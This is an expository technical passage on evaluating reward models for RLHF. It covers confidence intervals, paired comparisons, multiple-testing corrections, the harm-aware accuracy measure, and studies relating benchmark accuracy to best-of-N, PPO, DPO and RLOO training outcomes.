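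The effect of clustering varies widely. When Miller accounted for questions about the same passage, standard errors for Anthropic's models rose by only 10% on one reading test but tripled on another. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling contexts instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, but the ranking of the four language models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

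If a model had 70% accuracy in every domain, its overall RM-Bench average would have an interval of between ±1.0 and ±2.9 points. The three best models of 2024 were within 0.6 points of each other.

### Comparing two reward models

Overlap between two reward models' separate intervals doesn't show that the models are equally good. If both were scored on the same test, many pairs were probably easy for both or hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference between their scores.

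In the paired bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly draws prompts with replacement and records the difference between the two models' accuracies on each draw. Both models must be scored on the same draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it excludes zero, sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the models' difference in accuracy.

For independent pairs, a formula gives nearly the same answer. If $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $d$ the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right,

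$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}.$$

Here are two invented comparisons on 1,000 pairs. Model A scores 72% and model B 70% in both.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Unpaired interval | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many disagreements | 640 | 80 | 60 | 220 | 2.0 ± 4.0 | 2.0 ± 2.3 |
| Few disagreements | 675 | 45 | 25 | 255 | 2.0 ± 4.0 | 2.0 ± 1.6 |

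A 2-point difference could be noise in the first case but probably isn't in the second. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the accuracies alone, so benchmarks should publish results for every pair.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported that adding two loss terms to their margin-prediction model raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 71.5% on about 5,100 test dialogues, but they gave no confidence interval. An unpaired comparison gives an interval of about ±1.8 points around the 0.7-point gain, which includes zero. A paired comparison would exclude zero only if one version was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 6.5% of the dialogues. Even then, a second training run might give a different result.

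The formula also implies that an evaluator needs about $7.85\,d/\delta^2$ pairs to detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. If exactly one model is right on 14% of the pairs ($d = 0.14$), detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,220 pairs. Miller's example uses different assumptions and comes to 969 questions. With a subset of 100 pairs, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

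### The cost of looking at many subgroups

Splitting the invented results by domain and length produced nine accuracies. If an evaluator runs nine independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. With 20 tests, it is 64%.

Comparing many models has the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have produced at least one in 26%, but these tests overlapped because each model took part in three of them.

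The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With nine tests, a result's p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) must be below 0.05/9, or 0.0056, to count as significant. Confidence intervals become about 41% wider, so the evaluator needs twice as many pairs for the same precision.

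Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a less strict option for a large exploratory search. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings instead of the chance of any false alarm.

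The Hard accuracy of 21% in mathematics would remain significant under any of these corrections, since it is almost six standard errors below 50%. The split by length difference is less certain, because the p-value for 16 of 50 against 5 of 50 is about 0.007, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for nine tests. The padding experiment is therefore a better basis for the diagnosis.

Corrections also change published rankings. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five of the 15 differences between models were significant before correction and three afterwards. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on MMLU, an older benchmark. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, not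 just these eight, because an evaluator who picks gaps from a ranking has in effect looked at every comparison.

Another trap is to compare a significant result in one subgroup with a non-significant result in another. Li, Huang and colleagues tested their own reward model and a public Skywork model on pairs with human labels:

| Domain | Pairs | Own model | Skywork model | Difference, with unpaired interval |
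|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 16.6 ± 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 16.7 ± 10.1 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 6.0 ± 9.1 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | 14.6 ± 6.6 |

The difference is clear in three domains but could be noise in specialist knowledge. However, the differences in coding and specialist knowledge are only 10.6 points apart, with an interval of ±13.0, so these figures don't show that the domains differ or that the Skywork model's weakness is absent from specialist knowledge. Paired intervals would probably be narrower.

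An evaluator can search freely for patterns in a random half of the prompts, then test only the most interesting patterns on the other half. In the invented test, this would leave about 50 mathematics prompts for the second step, which is enough to confirm a Hard accuracy near 21% but not a difference of a few points between two models.

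## Can errors be weighted by the harm they do in training?

Margin-weighted accuracy weights each of a reward model's choices between two answers by the difference in their quality. In RLHF, however, the reward model's scores train the policy to give some answers more often and others less often, so the effect of a wrong score depends on which answers the policy already tends to give. Some wrong scores hardly affect training, and a few even speed it up.

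In April 2026, Shang, Strauss, Wei, Arora and Razin published a theory of these effects in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They used it to design a measure called harm-aware accuracy and tested how well the measure predicts the results of training.

### How a score moves the policy

RLHF usually uses policy-gradient methods, which compare the score $r(y)$ of each answer $y$ with $V$, the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The difference, $A(y) = r(y) - V$, is the answer's advantage.

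In the simplest version of the theory, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, called a logit. The higher an answer's logit, the more often the policy gives that answer. Training changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability.

The formula implies that two kinds of error do little harm. If a bad answer scores below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and training lowers its logit, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better answer. If the policy almost never gives a particular answer, $\pi(y)$ is close to zero, so even a very wrong score hardly moves the policy. A rare bad answer can still become a problem over a long training run if it scores higher than every other answer.

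### Why a low score for a mediocre answer can help

Shang and colleagues illustrate the most surprising case with five possible answers to one prompt. The best has a ground-truth reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%.

The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1.

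| Answer | Starting probability | Advantage, true rewards | Logit change, true rewards | Advantage, wrong score | Logit change, wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +1.0 | +0.050 | +1.9 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.8 | +0.400 | −0.1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1.0 | −0.150 | −0.1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer ten times as often. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the best answer becomes less likely at first even though its logit is rising.

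Training then slows down. Suppose the policy gives the mediocre answer a probability of 99% and the best answer 1%. The average score is about 0.8, so the best answer's advantage is only 0.2. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.002, one twenty-fifth of the initial rate.

With the wrong score, the best answer is the only one that scores above average, and its probability rises from the start. The bad answers also gain a little at first, because the much more common mediocre answer loses probability faster. The error helps because it steers the policy away from the mediocre answer, on which it would otherwise get stuck.

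Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best answer. As $p$ shrinks, the training time grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the true rewards and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ with the wrong score. The exponents are close, so making $p$ a million times smaller raises the ratio between the two bounds only about threefold. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the proof requires $p$ to be below about one in a million, so the numerical example shows the effect well outside the range the proof covers.

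The same mechanism can make a correctly ordered pair harmful. If a reward model scores the best answer at 1 and a common bad answer at 0.8, the order is right, but the policy may get stuck on the bad answer. The theory thus sorts errors as follows:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
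| A bad answer's score is too high but still below the policy's average | Benign |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best answer sooner |

Shang and colleagues also observed the stalling effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easy one with the half-point reward but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward.

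However, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither instruction. With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly with half points, even though one was much easier at the start.

### Simplifications in the theory

The theory covers a single prompt and treats each answer as one choice instead of a sequence of tokens. It leaves out the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The main proof also assumes that the policy can adjust each answer's logit independently.

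In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so training on one affects the others. For example, raising the probability of a correct proof with its last step missing may also raise the probability of the complete proof. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and the mediocre answer are extremely similar, giving the mediocre one a middling score may be necessary for the policy to reach the best. If training on the mediocre answer instead lowers the probability of the best one, the policy is delayed further and may never reach it.

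The theory also uses exact gradients, which include every possible answer, however rare. Real training uses a small sample. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, a sample of four answers includes it about 4% of the time. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) describes a trap in which rewarded answers become so rare that a batch contains none to pull the policy back. Shang and colleagues repeated their five-answer example with sampled gradients and saw the same stalling.

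Finally, errors on different prompts can cancel out or add up. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies training that treats the policy's most frequent answer as the correct label. It concludes that wrong labels matter only when the errors across a batch push the parameters in a common direction, which the errors it measured did not do. A hundred pushes of equal size add up to 100 if they share a direction, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated. A reward model's preference for long answers pushes the same way on many prompts, so the errors it causes could do more harm than the same number of unrelated errors. The paper's training runs used only one language model, so its result may not hold for others.

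### Harm-aware accuracy

An evaluator usually has only the order of the answers, not their ground-truth rewards, and so can't sort every error into these categories. Harm-aware accuracy (HAcc) uses the part of the theory that needs no ground-truth rewards. It counts an example as correct if the chosen answer has the highest score, as plain accuracy does, but also if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For $n$ examples with one or more rejected answers each,

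$$\text{HAcc} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x_i,y_{r,ik}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_{c,i}),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big],$$

where $\bar V(x_i)$ is an estimate of the policy's average score on the prompt. Shang and colleagues calculated it from ten sampled answers. Here are three cases:

| Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Policy's average | Plain accuracy | HAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
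| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Error | Correct |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Error | Error |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Correct | Correct |

In the first case, training lowers the logits of both answers, so their order matters little. In the second, it raises the logit of the rejected answer and lowers that of the chosen one. In the third, the rejected answer scores above average, so the policy could get stuck on it, but HAcc counts the pair as correct. HAcc leaves out some errors that plain accuracy counts, but it doesn't penalize harmful scores when the pair is ordered correctly.

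Two further measures take into account how likely the policy is to give the answers. Acc-W is a weighted version of plain accuracy, and HAcc-W applies the same weights to HAcc. The weight of an example is proportional to

$$\tilde\pi(y_c)\prod_k \tilde\pi(y_{r,k}), \qquad \tilde\pi(y) = \pi(y)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose that the two answers in one pair have values of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in another pair 0.4 and 0.25. The products are 0.30 and 0.10, so the first pair gets 75% of the weight and the second 25%. A reward model that orders only the first pair correctly has a plain accuracy of 50% and an Acc-W of 75%.

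Without the normalisation, short answers would dominate. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ and a 300-token answer about $10^{-90}$. After normalisation, both have a value of 0.5. But the normalised weight no longer shows how often the policy gives an answer, which is the quantity in the theory.

### The experiment with 13 reward models

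To test the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and ran each pairing three times, for 156 runs. The reward models ranged from weak to very strong, with RewardBench 2 scores between 30.6 and 84.1 where available. The prompts came from UltraFeedback.

The team trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy-gradient method. They drew four answers to each prompt and compared each answer's score with the average of the other three. They put the scores in each batch on a common scale so that a reward model would not have a stronger effect just because its scores were larger.

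Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the ground-truth reward. The team used it to label the preference pairs for calculating accuracy and to measure how much each policy improved. They measured both accuracy and improvement on the same 500 training prompts. Results on separate test prompts were nearly identical.

The next table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each measure and the improvement that the 13 reward models produced. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. The correlations are calculated from values in the paper's appendix, which are rounded and contain ties, so those for the two Llama models could be off by a few hundredths.

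| Policy | Plain accuracy | HAcc | Acc-W | HAcc-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

HAcc did clearly better than plain accuracy for the two Llama policies, but made almost no difference for the other two. Weighting by probability helped in some cases and hurt in others. Shang and colleagues emphasize that all the correlations in this setting are below 0.4 and that some are negative.

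With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these is close to that. Many of the reward models also produced nearly the same improvement. For the larger Llama policy, nine of the 13 gains were between 0.268 and 0.290, while repeated runs with the same reward model had standard deviations of up to 0.016, so the order of those nine is partly noise that no measure could predict.

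A developer may care more about picking one good reward model than about ranking all of them. Shang and colleagues define regret as the share of the largest possible gain that a developer loses by training with the most accurate reward model instead of the best one:

| Policy | Share of ranking errors that HAcc excuses | Regret, plain accuracy | Regret, HAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45% | 25.7% | 0% |
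| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20% | 17.7% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 11% | 16.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Under 1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Plain accuracy selects the reward model OffsetBias for all four policies. HAcc selects GRM-Llama3.2-3B instead for the first three. GRM was the best possible choice for both Llama policies but was worse than OffsetBias for OLMo. In these three cases, GRM led OffsetBias on HAcc by only two, four and one of the 500 prompts.

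For the larger Llama policy, choosing by plain accuracy was no better than choosing at random, which would have had an average regret of 24.8%.

Training with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward lowered the smaller Llama policy's ground-truth reward by 1.945, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.348 to 0.457. Yet the same reward model produced the largest gain for OLMo. Plain accuracy did not predict the failure with Llama, since the reward model scored 82.8%, sixth of the 13. HAcc depends on the policy, so it could have distinguished the two cases, but it was 85.0% for Llama and 85.4% for OLMo.

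### Other data and judges

Shang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with different test pairs, training prompts and judges. These are the rank correlations for the smaller Llama policy:

| Setting | Plain accuracy | HAcc |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Training and accuracy on WildChat prompts | −0.27 | −0.15 |
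| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as ground truth | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Win rate against the starting policy, judged by GPT-4 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

HAcc did better in every row, but changing the setting often mattered more than changing the measure. On RewardBench 2, relabelled by ArmoRM, both measures ranked the same reward model first for all four policies. Training with that model gave each policy one of its four smallest gains, and gave OLMo its smallest. Test pairs that resemble the training prompts were a better guide to the gains from training.

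The correlations with Skywork as ground truth are high partly because five of the 13 reward models in that test belong to the same series as the judge. Those five produced the five largest gains. Models from one series tend to share training data, so they may agree with the judge both on the test pairs and on what counts as an improvement. Among the other eight reward models, the correlations fell to 0.50 for plain accuracy and 0.67 for HAcc.

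With GPT judges, HAcc had a large advantage only for the smaller Llama policy. For the other three policies, the two measures' correlations with the win rate differed by no more than 0.03.

### The limits of HAcc

HAcc can never be lower than plain accuracy, because it accepts every example that plain accuracy accepts and some others as well:

$$\text{HAcc} = \text{plain accuracy} + \text{share of examples with an excused error}.$$

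How many errors HAcc discounts depends heavily on the policy. Averaged over the 13 reward models, HAcc was 8.0 points above plain accuracy for the larger Llama policy but less than 0.1 points above it for Qwen. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction training, so its answers probably scored low and almost no rejected answer fell below their average. HAcc values therefore can't be compared across policies.

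The dependence becomes a problem as the policy improves. On a fixed test set, more rejected answers fall below the policy's rising average. Once all of them do, every reward model has an HAcc of 100%, even one that orders the pairs at random. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing new test answers from the current policy, but then someone has to label them.

Even before that point, a reward model that assigns scores at random gets more than 50%. If its scores for the policy's answers and the test answers come from the same symmetric distribution, both answers score below average in a quarter of the pairs, and half of those pairs are in the wrong order. HAcc counts these errors, one eighth of all pairs, as correct, so the model scores 62.5%.

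A style bias can raise HAcc too. If the policy always uses Markdown and the test answers don't, a reward model that gives Markdown a large bonus will score all the test answers below the policy's average. Its HAcc will be 100%, whether or not it scores the policy's good answers above the bad ones.

HAcc can also fail to penalize a serious error. When the chosen answer scores below average, training pushes the policy away from it. This does little harm if the answer is mediocre or the policy has better ones available. If it is the best answer the policy can give, the low score is a serious error, but HAcc does not penalize it as long as the rejected answers also score below average.

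Shang and colleagues suspect that no measure based only on the order of answers can predict training well, because the order carries too little information about the ground-truth reward. Developers who still use HAcc need only a little extra computation, because they can sample the policy's answers once and reuse them for every reward model. If they also report plain accuracy, the name of the policy and the share of errors excused, readers can see how much of a high score comes from excusing errors.

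## Which accuracy measure best predicts the trained model?

Plain accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well. It predicts reinforcement learning results less reliably, where several highly accurate reward models have produced poor policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, and three teams introduced earlier tested the link between accuracy and results by using many reward models and checking what each produced.

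| Study | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation with plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Share of the possible gain | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Share of the possible gain | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average score on seven tasks | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average score on nine tasks | −0.04* |
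| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | 9 | DPO | 12,190 votes by users | 0.71 (Pearson)* |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Gain in ground-truth reward | 0.20 |

Figures with an asterisk are calculated from the published scores. Pearson correlations measure how closely the results follow a straight line, and the other correlations are Spearman rank correlations. The last row uses accuracy on the policy's own answers.

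The correlations from small studies are very uncertain. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.71 runs from 0.08 to 0.93, whereas with 113 models the interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.82 to 0.91.

### Best-of-N

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the ground-truth reward, with the other nine as candidates. This gave 90 combinations, which are not independent because they involve only ten models.

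For each combination, the team compared the result of optimizing with the candidate to the result of optimizing with the ground truth. If $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi_r$ the policy optimized with the candidate and $\pi_*$ the policy optimized with the ground truth,

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

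If the ground truth raises the average reward from 2 to 6 and the candidate raises it to 5, the candidate achieves 75% of the possible gain.

More accurate candidates generally gave better results, but candidates with similar accuracy could differ widely. The team also checked how well a developer would do by always picking the most accurate of the nine candidates. They ranked the candidates by result and averaged the reciprocal of the chosen candidate's rank, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with the 0.31 expected from a random choice.

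A simple model shows why accuracy should predict best-of-N. Suppose that a reward model's score is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Wen and colleagues use this model to relate accuracy to over-optimization, the loss of true quality that comes from pursuing an imperfect score. They solve the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple formula. If $a$ is plain accuracy, the share of the possible gain from best-of-N is

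$$\sin\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not the policy.

| Plain accuracy | Share of the possible gain | Margin-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 65% |
| 70% | 59% | 79% |
| 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, margin-weighted accuracy increases whenever plain accuracy does, so both measures rank reward models in the same order. Weighting can improve the prediction only if reward models differ in where they make errors, for example because one makes large mistakes on long answers.

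Real reward models differ from the simple model. When Wen and colleagues used one of the ten as ground truth, the true reward hardly fell as they selected more strongly for the candidates' scores. When they used another, the accuracies were similar, but the true reward fell noticeably for almost every candidate, which independent noise cannot explain.

The strongest evidence comes from Malik and colleagues. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model at an early stage of instruction training, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of its selected answers across these tasks.

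The factuality section had the highest correlation of the six. The mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and code especially well, so a developer with a particular task in mind should look at the matching section. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, possibly because none of the seven tasks directly tests the same skills.

Malik and colleagues chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models fewer wrong answers to reject. The correlation may therefore be lower than 0.87 for a developer whose policy already answers most prompts correctly.

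### More answers per prompt

RewardBench 2 requires the reward model to find the best of four answers. Wen and colleagues tested the value of extra answers by comparing measures based on two answers per prompt with measures based on five. These are the rank correlations with the share of the possible gain:

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers | 0.635 | 0.642 |
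| Pairwise accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best-of-five measure (Bo5) | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Pearson correlation with the ground-truth scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, a rank correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Accuracy measures that used five answers predicted the trained model better than those that used two, and most of the five-answer measures did about equally well. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor.

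Bo5 and the Pearson correlation require ground-truth scores, so they are this experiment's closest test of whether preference margins help. They did no better than ξ, which uses only the order. But the ten reward models differed mainly in the number of random label flips, which is close to the case where margin-weighted and plain accuracy agree, so the experiment doesn't show whether margins would help with reward models that have different biases.

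Extra answers also take more work to produce and compare. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of answers, adding answers per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank in larger test sets. When they fixed the number of human comparisons, extra answers still helped at first for best-of-N but made little difference for PPO.

### Do hard pairs predict better?

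Wen and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each RewardBench category. The table compares how well accuracy on the Chat and Chat Hard pairs predicted the gain on different kinds of prompt.

| Prompts on which they measured the gain | Chat accuracy, best-of-N | Chat Hard accuracy, best-of-N | Chat accuracy, PPO | Chat Hard accuracy, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 | 0.349 | 0.500 |
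| Chat Hard | 0.493 | 0.682 | 0.314 | 0.484 |
| Code | 0.504 | 0.634 | 0.384 | 0.450 |
| Mathematics | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.185 | 0.275 |
| Safety | 0.515 | 0.705 | 0.359 | 0.521 |

Chat Hard was the better predictor in all ten comparisons, even for the gain on ordinary chat prompts. This is probably because most reward models get the easy pairs right, so those pairs do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. But the ten comparisons all involve the same reward models, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate experiments. The labels also came from whichever model served as ground truth, so the result does not show that the traps in Chat Hard explain its advantage.

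Neither set predicted the gain in mathematics well. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.610. For PPO, the correlation was only 0.145, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

The most useful pairs also depended on the method. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by ground-truth reward and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer gave the best predictions for best-of-N, while pairs of a very good and a middling answer worked best for PPO. They explain that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model increasingly has to judge good answers. A test set for PPO should therefore include pairs in which both answers are decent.

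Accuracy also became a steadily worse predictor of the PPO results as the team replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, while its correlation with the best-of-N results changed less.

### Human votes after DPO

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* measured the outcome with people's votes instead of another reward model. The researchers drew 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored the answers. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers paired the top answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

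Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models. The model trained with Athene-RM-70B was rated highest, at 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was rated lowest, at 1172. The original Llama model was rated 1178. Each rating is uncertain by about ±10 points, so the four lowest-rated trained models may be no worse than the original.

Here is how well different accuracies predict these ratings. The correlations are calculations from the published scores.

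| Test pairs | Pearson correlation with the policy's rating |
|---|---|
| All pairs with user votes | 0.71 |
| Hard prompts | 0.75 |
| Easy prompts | 0.65 |
| Similar answers | 0.70 |
| Shorter answer won | −0.36 |
| Right and wrong answers, five subjects | 0.60 |
| Right and wrong answers, mathematics only | 0.75 |

With nine reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The difference between the correlations for hard and easy prompts is far too small to show that accuracy on hard prompts is the better predictor.

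The negative correlation for pairs in which the shorter answer won depends mostly on two reward models. Nemotron did best on these pairs but produced the lowest-rated policy, while InternLM2-7B did worst and produced the third-best. Users who like long answers may have preferred the policies that gave them. Accuracy on style-misleading pairs could still help a developer who wants to avoid needless length, but this experiment did not measure how well the policies avoided it.

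When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on user votes fell slightly, but the correlations with accuracy on right and wrong answers did not change. Tests that use right and wrong answers may therefore be safer when correctness matters more than popularity.

Plain accuracy predicted the ratings better than the more elaborate measures calculated from the same votes, such as how well a reward model ranks 20 language models overall. The researchers also tried different ways of combining results from six categories of prompt. After they put the categories on a common scale, a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average or best results. The highest correlation was 0.80.

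The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area of the reward model. This is plausible, but they compared many combinations on only nine reward models, so the best combination would probably do worse in a new experiment.

### PPO and the origin of the reward model

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. They report the best checkpoint for each reward model over a range of training settings.

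| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine matching reward models differ by up to 18.7 points in accuracy, but the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest accuracy of all, but barely improved the policy.

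These three were also the best of the 17 in best-of-N, where the answers came from the same starting policy. They could therefore rank Tulu's initial answers well, so the problem must have arisen during training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to output from the language model they were built on. This could contribute to the problem, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

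The team scored the same reward models on four other tests. The next table leaves out the three models trained on flipped labels. The rank correlations were calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Best-of-N, 14 reward models | PPO, 14 reward models | PPO, the 9 matching models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.56 | −0.78 | −0.22 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.67 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| RM-Bench | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.23 |
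| PPE, user votes | 0.86 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| PPE, right and wrong answers | 0.74 | −0.61 | −0.44 |

All five tests predict best-of-N results but not PPO results. The strong negative correlations come mainly from the five mismatched reward models, which have high scores and poor results. Among the nine matching models, no correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with policy performance after PPO. The runs by Malik and colleagues do not support this as a general rule. However, those runs use the overall RM-Bench score, so they do not test Hard accuracy on its own.

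The correlation can also depend on which reward models are included. For the nine matching models, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is −0.26. Adding the three models trained on flipped labels raises it to 0.88. A developer can thus use accuracy to identify a very bad reward model, but it may not help them choose among good ones.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly. Their evidence that a reward model's origin matters comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models. The results of the 13-model experiment on harm-aware accuracy only partly agree with that evidence, because some reward models from outside the policy's family also worked well.

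### Reward variance

Even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers almost equal scores, because every answer's advantage is then close to zero.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. If $V$ is the variance of the scores for the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts, the time grows at least in proportion to

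$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. This minimum applies however accurate the reward model is. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the ground-truth scores without changing their order.

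| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

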